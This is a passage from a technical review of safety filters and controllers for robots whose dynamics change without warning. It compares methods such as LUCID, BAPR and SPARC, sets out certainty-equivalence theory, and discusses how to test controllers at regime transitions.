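For example, Cao and Bansal trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. When the car entered the zone at step 10, the prediction error rose sharply, V fell, and the fallback policy steered the car past the obstacle.

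Two other adaptive filters also crashed. One compared the predictions of several networks and became more cautious when they disagreed, but the networks all made the same mistake, so they agreed. The other checked whether the value function was consistent with its training target, and the two were consistent because both came from the same wrong model. A designer should therefore compare predictions with observations, since agreement between parts of a model doesn't show that the model is right.

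Entering the slippery zone early may have helped. Suppose the filter uses Cao and Bansal's robot-arm settings, a target of 20% and γ = 0.05, and keeps every error of the run. Suppose also that α is still at its target when the change comes. The radius then covers the new error after one miss if ten accurate predictions came before the change, but only after five misses if there were 200.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of four filters in three conditions, 480 runs in all. In one condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. Their filter and the one based on disagreement between networks still rescued many of these throws, but the other two rescued hardly any. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many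 throws as the next best. The search raised the average computing time per step from about 18 to 40 ms, within the 67 ms available.

An advantage of replays is that every filter receives the same proposed actions. In a simulated task that ran freely, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures when the model's timing changed or its images were delayed, but it often stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often under these changes, though it left more runs unfinished than it had before them.

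Cao and Bansal's formal guarantee is loose. With the simulation settings and a run of 100 steps, up to 47% of the errors may exceed the radius, and even this limit holds only with 95% probability. The guarantee also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which they acknowledge may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. The cap also comes from the calibration runs, so if a change causes much larger errors than those runs contained, the search does not reach the real next state.

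### Searching for the worst plausible outcome

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, build the caution in before the robot starts. Their method, LUCID, uses a world model that predicts a probability distribution over next states. An adversary, itself a neural network, changes that distribution to make the outcome as bad as possible, and the safety value becomes

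V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of min over plausible dynamics of E[V(z′)]}

The altered distribution is "plausible" if its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original prediction stays within a limit and the states it leads to are within a limit on how far they can differ from the training data. Conformal prediction sets both limits from held-out runs, using the largest score in each run. Training then pits the adversary against a fallback policy, so the robot also learns actions that work in bad conditions.

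The divergence limit determines which regimes the adversary can choose. If the model gives ice a probability p and dry road the rest, a prediction of certain ice diverges from the model's by ln(1/p) nats, which is 0.7 nats for p = 50% and 4.6 nats for p = 1%. If p is zero, the divergence is infinite, so the adversary can never choose ice. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that LUCID can't recover outcomes that the world model hasn't learned to represent.

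The first test of the method used a simulated car with known physics, so the correct worst case could be computed. In one version, the sign of the steering command flipped at random, much like the reversed motor. In the other, random pushes shifted the car's position.

| Filter | Failures with random steering sign | Failures with random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted outcome | 11.4% | 21.8% |
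| Worst of ten sampled outcomes | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 3.8% | 2.1% |

LUCID's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the plausible set. With random pushes, it rejected 2.3% of safe states as unsafe and missed 6.6% of unsafe ones. When Seo and Bajcsy doubled the divergence limit, it rejected 73.3% of safe states. When they halved the limit, it missed 27.1% of unsafe ones. When they dropped the requirement that states resemble the training data, it rejected 75.9% of safe states.

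In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied and were hidden from the robot. With one of the control policies, LUCID cut failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. A filter that used the average outcome left failures at 54%. In another test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 had no failures in any setting, compared with 10 without a filter. However, the share of replays that completed the task barely changed, at 34% and 33%.

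In the hardware test, the robot had to serve the fried egg from a spatula without dropping it or turning it over. The spatula was bare, covered in Scotch tape or covered in heavy-duty tape. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings on all three surfaces. They report that LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. They also used LUCID to choose among actions proposed by a large pretrained policy, which raised the policy's success rate from 35% to 70% over 20 trials.

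These tests show that a robot can cope with an unknown surface, but the surface never changes during a run. The world model on the hardware predicts from the last eight steps. If those steps strongly indicate a sticky surface and it suddenly becomes slippery, the robot's motion may fall outside the divergence limit until newer steps replace the old ones.

### Before the first error or after it

A margin helps with the first dangerous action after a change only if it is already wide enough when the robot chooses that action.

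| System | Source of the margin | Margin before the first error after a change | Response to new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Shielding | Errors from the current episode | None during the first 100 steps, then based on the old context | Widens, and the context estimate changes too |
| *When World Models Lie* | Errors from the current run | At its cap when the run starts, later as narrow as recent errors allow | Widens up to the cap |
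| LUCID | Errors from held-out runs | Already in place for outcomes that the world model has learned | Limits stay the same |

Only LUCID is designed to be ready before any prediction error appears. The other two filters can still prevent an accident if the first errors are harmless, as they were when the simulated car entered the slippery zone some distance from the obstacle.

The car on ice might get no such warning. As long as it holds its speed, the network's predictions stay accurate and the margin stays at 1.9 m. The car brakes when the obstacle is 27.4 m away. The first large error appears 0.1 s later, when the car needs over 100 m to stop. Continuing to drive was dangerous but caused no prediction error. A faster update can't help, because the detection delay includes the long period before braking, when there was no error to detect.

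LUCID could slow the car before it reaches ice, if the training data contained enough ice for the model to assign it some probability. But on a long dry road, it would keep slowing the car whenever the view ahead is short, unless the recent history rules out ice. LBA-CBF makes a similar compromise through its tolerance.

The two approaches could be combined. A plausible set from training would cover the known regimes from the start, and observed errors would widen it when the robot meets a new one. Seo and Bajcsy suggest adaptive calibration as future work.

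### How much caution the representation forces

A filter that refuses every action has no misses, so a low miss rate is little evidence that the robot can still do its job. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much unnecessary refusal comes from the latent state itself.

Recorded transitions, each labeled "safe" or "hazard", are grouped into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe transitions in it. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

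Keeping the car at 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead is safe on a dry road but hazardous on ice. If the latent state contains only speed and distance, both cases fall into the same cell. The filter must then block the action on every road, whatever the threshold. A latent state that includes evidence about the surface could distinguish the two cases.

Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block that was visible in the camera images. They compared three latent states: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model trained with them, and one from a separate network trained on safety labels alone.

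Each filter scores how dangerous an action looks and has a conformal threshold with a 2% miss rate. The calibration data contained the scores of 598 hazards. Since 0.02 × (598 + 1) is just under 12, the threshold is the 11th-lowest of these scores, and the filter refuses any action that scores at least that high.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | Goals reached |
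|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. But the filter on the plain world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its latent state kept almost no information about the block. Its overall rate stayed near 2% because it caught nearly all the collisions with walls. An average over all hazards can thus hide frequent misses on one kind of hazard, just as an average over time can hide frequent misses after a change.

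With the separate network, the ball reached as many goals as it did without any filter. Contact with the block ended 1% of episodes instead of 11%, and contact with a wall ended 6% instead of 37%. With the other two filters, wall contact ended 1% of episodes or fewer, partly because those filters stopped the ball in most episodes.

The overlap depends on how finely the designer divides the data. For the separate network, it was 52–54% with half as many groups of latent states and 37% with twice as many, so it is useful only for comparing latent states at the same resolution. The overlap also doesn't fully determine how a trained filter behaves, because a classifier can separate transitions within a cell. A classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate network's latent state.

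The maze's dynamics never changed, and the hazards used for calibration came from random actions, not from the planner that the filter later supervised. To apply the measure to hidden contexts, a designer would need recorded transitions from each regime, including the first steps after a change, when the latent state may still reflect the old regime.

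## Deciding when a single estimate is enough

Every method that considers several possible regimes requires extra computation or calibration data, or gives up some speed. A point estimate has few of these drawbacks and often works. For example, the quadrotor that AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated completed every run using only the best-fitting model. For some systems, control theorists have proved that an engineer loses nothing, or almost nothing, by treating an estimate as exact.

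### Where the best guess is optimal

The classic case where a single estimate is enough is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The next state is a known linear function of the present state and the command, plus Gaussian noise. The sensor readings are also linear functions of the state with added noise, so the state is hidden. The goal is to minimise the average of squared deviations and squared commands.

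Suppose a cart has to stay at a set distance from a wall, and x is its deviation from that distance. A Kalman filter gives x a mean x̂ and a variance P. If a command u shifts the cart by u metres, the expected squared deviation afterwards is

E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + P

The command affects only the first term, so the best command is the same however large P is. This remains true for longer plans because the commands in such a system don't affect the later variances either, so probing has no benefit. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) restates the result that the optimal command is Kx̂, where K is the gain that would be optimal if the sensors showed the true state.

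Some hidden contexts fit this mould. A slowly drifting wind adds a push to the motion, so an engineer can treat the push as one more component of the state and let the Kalman filter estimate it. Motor gain doesn't fit, because it multiplies the command. If the deviation x is known but the gain g has mean ḡ, then

E[(x + g·u)²] = (x + ḡ·u)² + u² · Var(g)

Larger commands now add uncertainty, so the best command is smaller than it would be if ḡ were exact. For a motor that is equally likely to be normal or reversed, ḡ is 0 and the best single command is to do nothing.

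### Small errors in the dynamics

Mania and colleagues ask how much certainty equivalence costs when the dynamics themselves are uncertain. The system follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w with unknown matrices A and B. An engineer estimates both from data, computes the controller as if the estimates were exact and leaves it running. If neither estimate is off by more than ε, and ε is small enough, then

average cost − lowest possible average cost ≤ C ε²

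where C depends on the system. An earlier robust controller, which allows for the estimation error in its design, has a bound proportional to ε. Halving the error therefore cuts the first bound to a quarter but the second only to half.

The extra cost grows with the square of the estimation error because the cost is flat at its minimum, where the gain K is correct. An error of ε in the matrices changes the computed K by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and a small error in K raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error.

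We can calculate the effect exactly for a cart with A = 1 and B = 1 when deviations and commands count equally and only the estimate of B is wrong.

| Estimated B (true value 1) | Extra average cost |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0015% |
| 0.9 | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| −1 | Unlimited, as the deviation grows by 62% per step |

This is about the strongest case for point estimates. An estimate that is wrong by half worsens performance by less than 5%, and a safety margin for that error would probably worsen it more. But the theorem covers this cart only if the error is below about 0.09%, because Mania and colleagues chose simple formulas over tight ones when they derived its constants.

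They also show that no single error tolerance works for every system. If the true B is tiny and the estimate is exactly zero, no controller can stabilise the estimated system, however small the error. Averaging a normal motor and a reversed one gives an estimate of zero. They note that the robust controller tolerates much larger errors than the certainty-equivalent one, which performs better only once the estimate is good.

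With N measurements, the estimation error ε typically shrinks as 1/√N, so the loss in control performance, which scales as ε², shrinks as 1/N. Mania and colleagues prove a similar ε² bound when the state is hidden as well.

### Walls and jumps

Neither result includes a constraint such as a wall. Suppose random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 m disturb the cart at every step, and the wall is 3 m from the target position. The optimal controller, which knows A and B perfectly, would put the cart past the wall in about one step in 360. The cost function would penalize this only as a deviation of slightly over 3 m.

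The theory is weaker when the problem has constraints. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that certainty equivalence remains optimal under constraints if the controller plans one step ahead. For longer plans, it proves this only for part of the state space. This is because, if a limit may come into force later, some disturbances will harm performance more than others of the same size, so the controller needs to know more than the mean.

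The theorems also assume that A and B stay fixed. When a motor reverses, the error in B jumps from nearly 0 to 2, and the last row of the table applies. Even if a controller recovers within seconds, its speed doesn't affect the result, because those seconds don't change an average over unlimited time.

Mania and colleagues also cover a controller that keeps learning. It adds random noise to its commands and reduces the variance of that noise as 1/√t. After an hour at ten steps a second, the variance is about 1/190 of its initial value. This schedule is sensible for a constant system, but if the dynamics change after that hour, little noise is left to reveal the change.

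### BAPR and the reversed motors

Zhang and colleagues tested a point estimate on changes that these theorems exclude. Their method, BAPR, controls a simulated running robot with six motor channels. In each of four modes, a different set of three channels works in reverse. The mode changes every 250 steps without warning, while the robot keeps running. The results below come from the paper's third version, dated 20 October 2026. An earlier abstract under the same title describes a different method, which became more conservative whenever it detected a change.

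The designers know the four reversal patterns in advance, so the controller only has to find out which one applies.

1. A set of five neural networks compares the robot's state before and after a step and estimates the signal that drove the motors.
2. A filter compares this estimate with the signal that each mode would have produced from the command. It then updates four probabilities, with a hazard rate of 0.002.
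3. The controller takes the most probable mode and flips the signs of the commands accordingly. The motors then receive what a policy trained in one fixed mode intended.

If the chosen mode is right, the robot moves exactly as it would in the mode the policy was trained for. If it is wrong, the squared error in the motor signal, before noise and motor limits, is

‖error‖² = 4 Σ q_j²

where q_j is the intended command on channel j and the sum covers only the channels whose sign the controller has wrong. Some pairs of modes differ on just two channels. If the intended commands there are 0.5 and 0.1, confusing the modes causes an error of 1.02, but if both are 0.05, the error is only 0.14.

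This makes reversed motors a favourable case. A channel with a command of zero provides no evidence about its sign, but a wrong sign does no harm there either. Larger commands make a wrong sign both more harmful and easier to detect. The car is a less favourable case, because driving at constant speed reveals almost nothing about the ice while using up braking distance.

Zhang and colleagues trained ten policies per method and gave each the same amount of practice.

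| Controller | Return with switching modes | Return with a constant mode |
|---|---|---|
| BAPR's policy, given the true mode | 3,422 | 3,433 |
| BAPR | 3,297 | 3,404 |
| RE-SAC-0 (SAC with five value networks) | 2,360 | 2,436 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard baseline | 2,287 | 2,383 |
| ESCP (uses a 16-step history) | 2,046 | 2,117 |
| BAPR's policy without sign correction | 340 | 560 |

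Having to infer the mode reduced BAPR's return by less than 4%. It chose the right mode 98.55% of the time, and its first correct choice came a median of three steps after a switch. Accuracy was this high partly because each mode lasted a long time. Over the first eight steps after a switch, BAPR chose the wrong mode 46.8% of the time, or for about 3.7 steps per switch. If the mode changed every 25 steps, those errors alone would make it wrong 15% of the time.

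The comparison wasn't entirely even. BAPR's networks also learned from 178,000 transitions labelled with the true mode, which the practice budget doesn't count.

BAPR also failed the composite test that Zhang and colleagues had registered in advance. Among other conditions, it had to beat SAC with at least 8 of the 10 policies and in at least 24 of the 30 combinations of policy and test sequence. It did so with 7 policies and in 23 combinations. When given the true mode, BAPR's policy also had to beat SAC by at least 10% in 8 of the 10 cases, and it did so in 7. BAPR's average advantage over SAC was still clear, at 1,010 points (95% confidence interval 392 to 1,628). In the three cases that BAPR lost, knowing the true mode would have helped little or not at all, so the policy limited the result more than the inference did. In a later comparison, BAPR beat SAC with all five new policies.

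A second experiment, with a simulated two-joint arm, compares a point estimate with a full posterior more directly. Zhang and colleagues gave another SAC policy the full list of mode probabilities and let it learn how to use them. It scored −14.4, compared with −6.8 for BAPR, which used the same kind of filter but acted only on the most probable mode. However, BAPR had the exact correction for each mode built in, while the SAC policy had to learn it, so the result doesn't show that the discarded probabilities were useless.

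In the same experiment, combining evidence over time raised the accuracy of the chosen mode from 51% to 81%, but it didn't improve the return. Going by the error formula, this may be because many of the mistakes involved commands too small to matter.

All these figures measure return, not safety violations, and neither robot can end a run by falling over. When Zhang and colleagues tried a four-legged robot, two of three trained policies fell at least once even when given the true mode. Two other robots fell before the first switch in every test. The method also works only if the controller can exactly undo the change in dynamics. A reversed motor can still deliver any force if the command changes sign, but no command restores a tyre's grip on ice.

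### When a posterior is worse than a point

A posterior depends on the model behind it, and can be wrong if that model assumes a shape that doesn't fit the truth. Benad and colleagues argue that this is a problem for encoders such as VariBAD's, because a training penalty keeps their Gaussian posteriors close to a standard Gaussian centred on zero. A normal and a reversed motor are easiest to tell apart if the encoder places them far apart, on opposite sides of zero. The penalty pulls both towards zero, which puts probability on values that correspond to neither motor.

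Their experiments only partly support the argument. The researchers sorted tasks into two groups. In the first, a single policy that ignores the context can do well in every context, as with moderate changes in gravity. In the second, any such policy must do badly in at least one context, as with reversed motors. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | What the policy receives | One policy can suit all contexts | Contexts need different policies |
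|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Nothing about the context | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| DMA | One vector, as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA with a PEARL-style encoder | A context drawn from a Gaussian | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DMA*-SH | One vector, which sets some of the policy's weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the Gaussian version scored no worse than plain DMA, which passes on a single vector. It scored well below the full method, DMA*-SH, but that method also trains the encoder and uses its output differently. Benad and colleagues report that VariBAD failed on some of their simpler tasks, which fits the argument better. The table is stronger evidence for how a policy should use its estimate. An ordinary network that receives the state and the context side by side can only approximate their product, because its output is piecewise linear, whereas a network whose weights are set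 by the context can compute the product exactly.

The full method's vectors also contained less information about the context than those of plain DMA. They seem to leave out differences in mass, which hardly affect the best action, but keep the motor's direction. A good point estimate can be crude, as long as it separates the regimes that require different actions.

A posterior can also be wrong because the true regime is missing from the filter's list. Suppose the car's filter includes only dry road and ice, but the road is wet, with a friction of 0.6. An average reading of 0.6 favours dry road over ice by 0.67 nats. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the filter settles at about 99% dry road and 1% ice. Even a rule that uses the 95th percentile of the stopping distance then gives 25.5 m from 20 m/s, but the car needs 34 m. A simple average of the last ten readings would do better, giving a friction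 of about 0.6 and roughly the right distance.

The filter can also be overconfident because it treats each reading as separate evidence. Suppose the sensor's error stays the same for a whole second. On ice, an error of +0.4 makes ten successive readings equal 0.6. The filter counts these as 6.7 nats of evidence for dry road and multiplies the odds of dry road by about 800. The ten readings contain only as much information as one, so the correct factor is about 2. At the noise level assumed for this sensor, an error at least that large would occur in about one second in eleven. A controller set to allow a 5% risk could then fail to respond to the ice, because it would calculate a risk far below 5%.

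A designer can reduce the weight of each reading to allow for such repetition, but this also delays every correct detection. A more basic precaution is to check on recorded data whether regimes that the filter gave a 90% probability were correct about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their filter would pass this check, since its update deliberately discounts old evidence. Only the order of the probabilities matters when choosing the most probable regime, but their values also matter when limiting the probability of a collision.

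### One vector in unfamiliar conditions

A learned context vector doesn't rely on a list of regimes, which could be incomplete, but it may be meaningless in conditions that training didn't include. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications were, trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the rest.

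SPARC trains two policies at the same time. The first receives the car's true specifications, which a network compresses into a vector. The second predicts that vector from recent observations and actions. Only the second policy drives in the test, and it acts on one predicted vector with no measure of uncertainty.

| Policy | Unseen cars that finished a lap: Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
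|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and raw history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA (learns the same two parts one after the other) | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| True specifications | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

On familiar cars, the policy given the true specifications was the fastest on all three tracks. On unseen cars, it finished fewer laps than SPARC on two of the tracks. Unusual specifications are unfamiliar inputs to that policy, whereas SPARC uses a vector inferred from the car's motion, which reflects how the car actually handles. SPARC also finished more reliably on Grand Valley after an update changed the simulator's physics. It failed to finish with fewer than 5% of the unseen cars, compared with around 10% for the other policy, whose specifications didn't describe the new physics.

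This is good evidence that one vector can extend to new conditions, but the test left room for mistakes. The car stayed the same throughout, so the policy had time to identify it and could correct an early error at the next bend. On Catalunya, even a policy with no history finished every time. Grooten and colleagues didn't compare SPARC with a policy that receives a distribution, and they report no test in which the car or the physics changed during a lap. Leaving 2% of laps unfinished is also a good result only because this is a racing game; a 2% failure rate would be terrible for a braking system.

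### A checklist

The cases where point estimates succeed have much in common, and the theorems and failures show where problems are likely to arise. A designer can check five things before relying on a single estimate.

1. **Can the data separate the regimes?** They only have to separate regimes that call for different actions, but they must do so under the commands that the machine normally gives.
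2. **Does detection finish well before harm begins?** The comparison needs the slow detections as well as the average one.
3. **Is the safety quantity nearly linear in the context?** A quick test is to calculate it for two regimes and for the value halfway between them. If the middle result is far from the average of the other two, an averaged context will mislead.
4. **Is there margin left if the estimate is wrong?** The relevant error is the difference between regimes, not the estimator's reported standard deviation.
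5. **Is there a fallback that works in every regime?** It must still be available when the controller finds out that it needs it.

In a benign case, a 1 kg drone hovers 10 m above an empty field and winches up a 100 g parcel. It measures its vertical acceleration ten times a second, with an assumed noise of 0.5 m/s². The car drives at 20 m/s and meets ice 60 m before an obstacle.

| Question | Drone lifting a parcel | Car reaching ice |
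|---|---|---|
| Can the data separate the regimes? | Well enough, as a parcel and a downdraught need almost the same extra thrust | Barely at constant speed, well under firm braking |
| Is detection early enough? | About 0.7 s, in which the drone sinks 19 cm | No, even instant detection is too late |
| Is the safety quantity nearly linear? | Yes, hovering thrust is proportional to mass | No, halfway between the regimes the car needs 40.8 m, but the average of the two distances is 63.7 m |
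| Is there margin? | Almost 10 m of height | 41.9 m too little |
| Is there a fallback? | Climb | Gentle braking, but only from 15.3 m/s or less |

The drone can use a single estimate of its mass while hovering. It can't tell a parcel from a downdraught, but the thrust needed differs by less than 0.1 N between the two, and ordinary height control corrects that difference. A belief over both explanations would not make hovering safer. If the drone were about to fly between two walls, a single estimate might not be enough, because mass and wind affect a sharp turn differently.

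The car fails nearly every check, and at 20 m/s a posterior that forms only after the tyres reach the ice comes too late to prevent a collision. Slowing to 14 m/s leaves time to detect ice that begins 60 m before the obstacle. But if the ice begins only 40 m before it, a car still travelling at 14 m/s can't stop in time, because it needs 50 m. The speed limit therefore has to fall as the car approaches the obstacle, and the designer has to calculate it for ice whenever ice is possible. Below that limit, the controller can use its best guess of the friction for everything else, such as how hard to brake at first, and a wrong guess will make the ride somewhat less comfortable.

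## Testing a controller at regime transitions

A speed limit like the car's depends on an assumed detection delay, so the designer has to measure the delay of the finished controller. Most test scores average over every step of a run, and few steps come just after a transition.

### How a good average hides the failure

Suppose the regime changes every 250 steps and the controller's estimate is wrong for the first three steps after each change. The estimate is right in 247 of 250 steps, or 98.8%, yet wrong at every transition. BAPR's errors followed a similar pattern despite its 98.55% accuracy.

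Accuracy can also rank two estimators in the wrong order:

| Estimator | After a change | Overall accuracy | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong for 3 steps every time | 98.8% | 0.3 s |
| B | Right at once in 19 cases out of 20, wrong for 50 steps in the other | 99.0% | 5 s |

B scores higher. But if the car drives at 14 m/s and ice begins 60 m before an obstacle, it always stops in time with A and crashes one time in 20 with B.

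Totals of safety violations have the same weakness. Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+, a safety layer that adapts its constraints to forecasts of the context, on the simulated motorway merge. Under strong changes, the average violation count was 165.10 without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. These counts cover the whole run, so they don't show whether the remaining violations came just after the changes. LILAC+ also reads the current context directly from the simulator, so the test doesn't include the delay that inferring the context would add.

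### Two robot arms and a partner that changes strategy

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions from the moment another agent's behaviour changed. That behaviour was the hidden context, rather than friction or payload. All the tests were simulated. The collision tests ran in the robot simulator ManiSkill, and further detection tests used the cooking game Overcooked.

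Two arms share a workspace of 60 by 40 cm. One picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere, while its partner follows one of four scripts. A "helper" moves the object towards the first arm, a "competitor" races to grab it, a "blocker" gets in the way, and a "passive" partner hardly moves. The partner switches scripts once, between steps 30 and 100 of a 200-step episode, with each step lasting 50 ms. The researchers ran 240 episodes for each of five random seeds, or 1,200 in all, covering all 12 possible switches. They counted a collision whenever the ends of the two arms came within 10 cm of each other, even if they didn't touch.

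The paper's own detector, UA-ToM, is a small network attached to a larger robot-control model whose weights stay fixed. It maintains a belief state about the partner from step to step and compares it with a stored average for each script. It also processes recent observations and measures the error in its prediction of the partner's movement. It uses these signals to estimate the current script and the probability that the partner has just switched.

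Without detection, there were 2.34 collisions per episode after the switch. With detection, the average across methods was 1.11, about half as many. The methods differed greatly in speed:

| Method | Switches detected within 3 steps | Collisions after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Network given the partner's true script | 86.1% | 1.10 |
| UA-ToM | 85.7% | 1.01 |
| Mamba (sequence network) | 85.0% | 1.11 |
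| Transformer (sequence network) | 82.5% | 1.29 |
| LIAM (models other agents) | 62.4% | 0.99 |
| Run-length posterior | 58.1% | 1.06 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 33.2% | 1.15 |
| BToM (models other agents) | 30.4% | 1.20 |
| Oracle, told when the switch happens | – | 1.07 |
| No detection | – | 2.34 |

Every method scored 100% within five steps. Testing only at that tolerance would have made them look equally fast, although three steps last only 150 ms.

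LIAM had the fewest collisions (last column) although it caught only 62% of switches within three steps, and BToM, the slowest detector, had fewer than the Transformer. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so detecting the switch a few steps earlier made no measurable difference to collisions in this task.

To measure the harm that a change causes, a tester also needs runs in which nothing changes. The robot without detection had 3.96 collisions per episode in total, so 1.62 of them happened before its partner changed. Since the switch comes at step 65 on average, that is 2.5 collisions per 100 steps before it and 1.7 after it. The rate fell even though the robot never adapted, perhaps because the arms meet most often early on, when both reach for the object.

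A second test used 300-step episodes and ten seeds. It also counted the steps after the switch in which the ends of the arms were less than 15 cm apart.

| Method | Collisions after the switch | Steps at close range |
|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
| Network given the true script | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 4.9 ± 1.0 |
| No detection | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 0.9 |
| Oracle | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
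| Mamba | 3.5 ± 0.9 | 7.0 ± 0.7 |
| LIAM | 3.4 ± 0.5 | 13.4 ± 1.5 |

UA-ToM spent 4.8 steps at close range, compared with 5.3 for the oracle. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the oracle changing strategy all at once, which makes its path jump and briefly brings the arms close together, whereas UA-ToM revises its belief over five to ten steps. This is plausible, because a controller that knows when its partner changed still has to move safely from one strategy to the next. But if the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten seeds, the difference is only about one standard error.

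The benefit of detection also disappeared in this test. The robot without detection had 2.4 collisions, and none of the methods that had to infer the switch did better. The paper doesn't explain why detection halved collisions in the first test but not in this one. LIAM detected 97.3% of switches but spent nearly three times as long at close range as UA-ToM, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee safe behaviour afterwards.

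Some of the detection figures conflict. The paper reports that every method detected every switch within five steps, but it also gives average delays of 9.9 steps for UA-ToM and 12.4 for the GRU, and at least a quarter of the GRU's detections took six steps or more. The figures may come from different runs or use different definitions of a detection.

The three-step tolerance also covers both sides of the switch, so a false alarm just before the switch can count as a success. Naik and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but in a separate single-seed test UA-ToM had an F1 score of 0.558. F1 combines the share of switches caught with the share of alarms that were correct. If UA-ToM caught 86% of switches there too, nearly 60% of its alarms were false.

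The run-length posterior had an F1 score of zero in a similar test. One possible reason is that its constant hazard rate of 1/100 also keeps the probability of a change at the current step constant, so an alarm based on that probability can't respond to the data.

### Choosing the changes

The tester should schedule each change and record events by the number of steps since it happened. For each k, the basic result is

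V(k) = share of runs in violation k steps after the change

along with the same share for runs in which nothing changed. Guo and Su could measure exact delays because they began disturbing recorded traffic at a preset step, although no controller acted on their alarms.

Before seeing any results, the tester also has to choose a transition window, the period in which a late response can still cause harm. A car at 14 m/s reaches an obstacle 60 m away in 4.3 s, so a window of 43 steps would be reasonable.

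Tests are most informative when the regime changes close to the safety boundary. A car that brakes fully as soon as it recognises the ice needs 50 m to stop from 14 m/s, so it has only the remaining distance to detect the ice.

| Ice begins this far before the obstacle | Longest delay that avoids a crash |
|---|---|
| 40 m | None, even an oracle crashes |
| 55 m | 3 readings |
| 60 m | 7 readings |
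| 100 m | 35 readings |

Only distances between 40 m and 100 m distinguish a quick detector from a slow one, because nearly every detector passes at 100 m and every controller fails at 40 m unless it slowed down beforehand.

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, test their controller on an abrupt change in dynamics, a gradual one and a slowly drifting sensor. This is a good range of changes, but each begins at step 300 and goes in one direction. The paper plots trajectories but doesn't report the number of runs or a violation rate. A controller could also adapt rather slowly and still pass, because the target it follows swings between −1 and 1, well inside the safety limits of −3 and 3, and because deviations die out faster on their own after the abrupt change, by about 7% per step instead of 3%.

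Small changes can be more dangerous than large ones because they are harder to detect. Suppose the surface changes from dry to damp and friction falls from 0.8 to 0.65. Each reading then provides 0.125 nats of evidence, compared with 2 nats on ice. With one false alarm an hour, even a detector designed for this change needs about 60 readings on average, during which the car travels 83 m at 14 m/s. The car is therefore still using the dry-road model when it nears the obstacle. It starts braking 12.5 m away but needs 15.4 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. If the surface turns to ice instead, the car detects the change after about 7 m and stops with 3 m to spare. An extra margin of 3 m would prevent the crash on the damp road, but testing only on ice wouldn't show that the margin is needed.

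The direction of a change also affects how dangerous it is and how hard it is to detect. The dangerous change is from dry road to ice, because a car that still assumes ice on a dry road only brakes too early. If a test contains equal numbers of both changes, its overall crash rate is half the rate for the dangerous change. In the two-arm study, a helper turning into a competitor was consistently the hardest switch to detect, because helpers and competitors approach the object in a similar way.

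The tester should also vary how long the old regime lasts, since an estimator that never discounts old data may pass after five seconds of dry road and fail after an hour. Background conditions should vary too, because holding them constant can hide most of a detector's advantage. Guo and Su compared their detector with an ordinary CUSUM at the same false-alarm level. When traffic stayed in either its low-error or its high-error group, their detector's average delay was 11.8 steps, 4% shorter than the CUSUM's 12.3. When traffic moved between the groups according to a Markov chain, their detector's average delay was 11.2 steps, 40% shorter than the CUSUM's 18.7.

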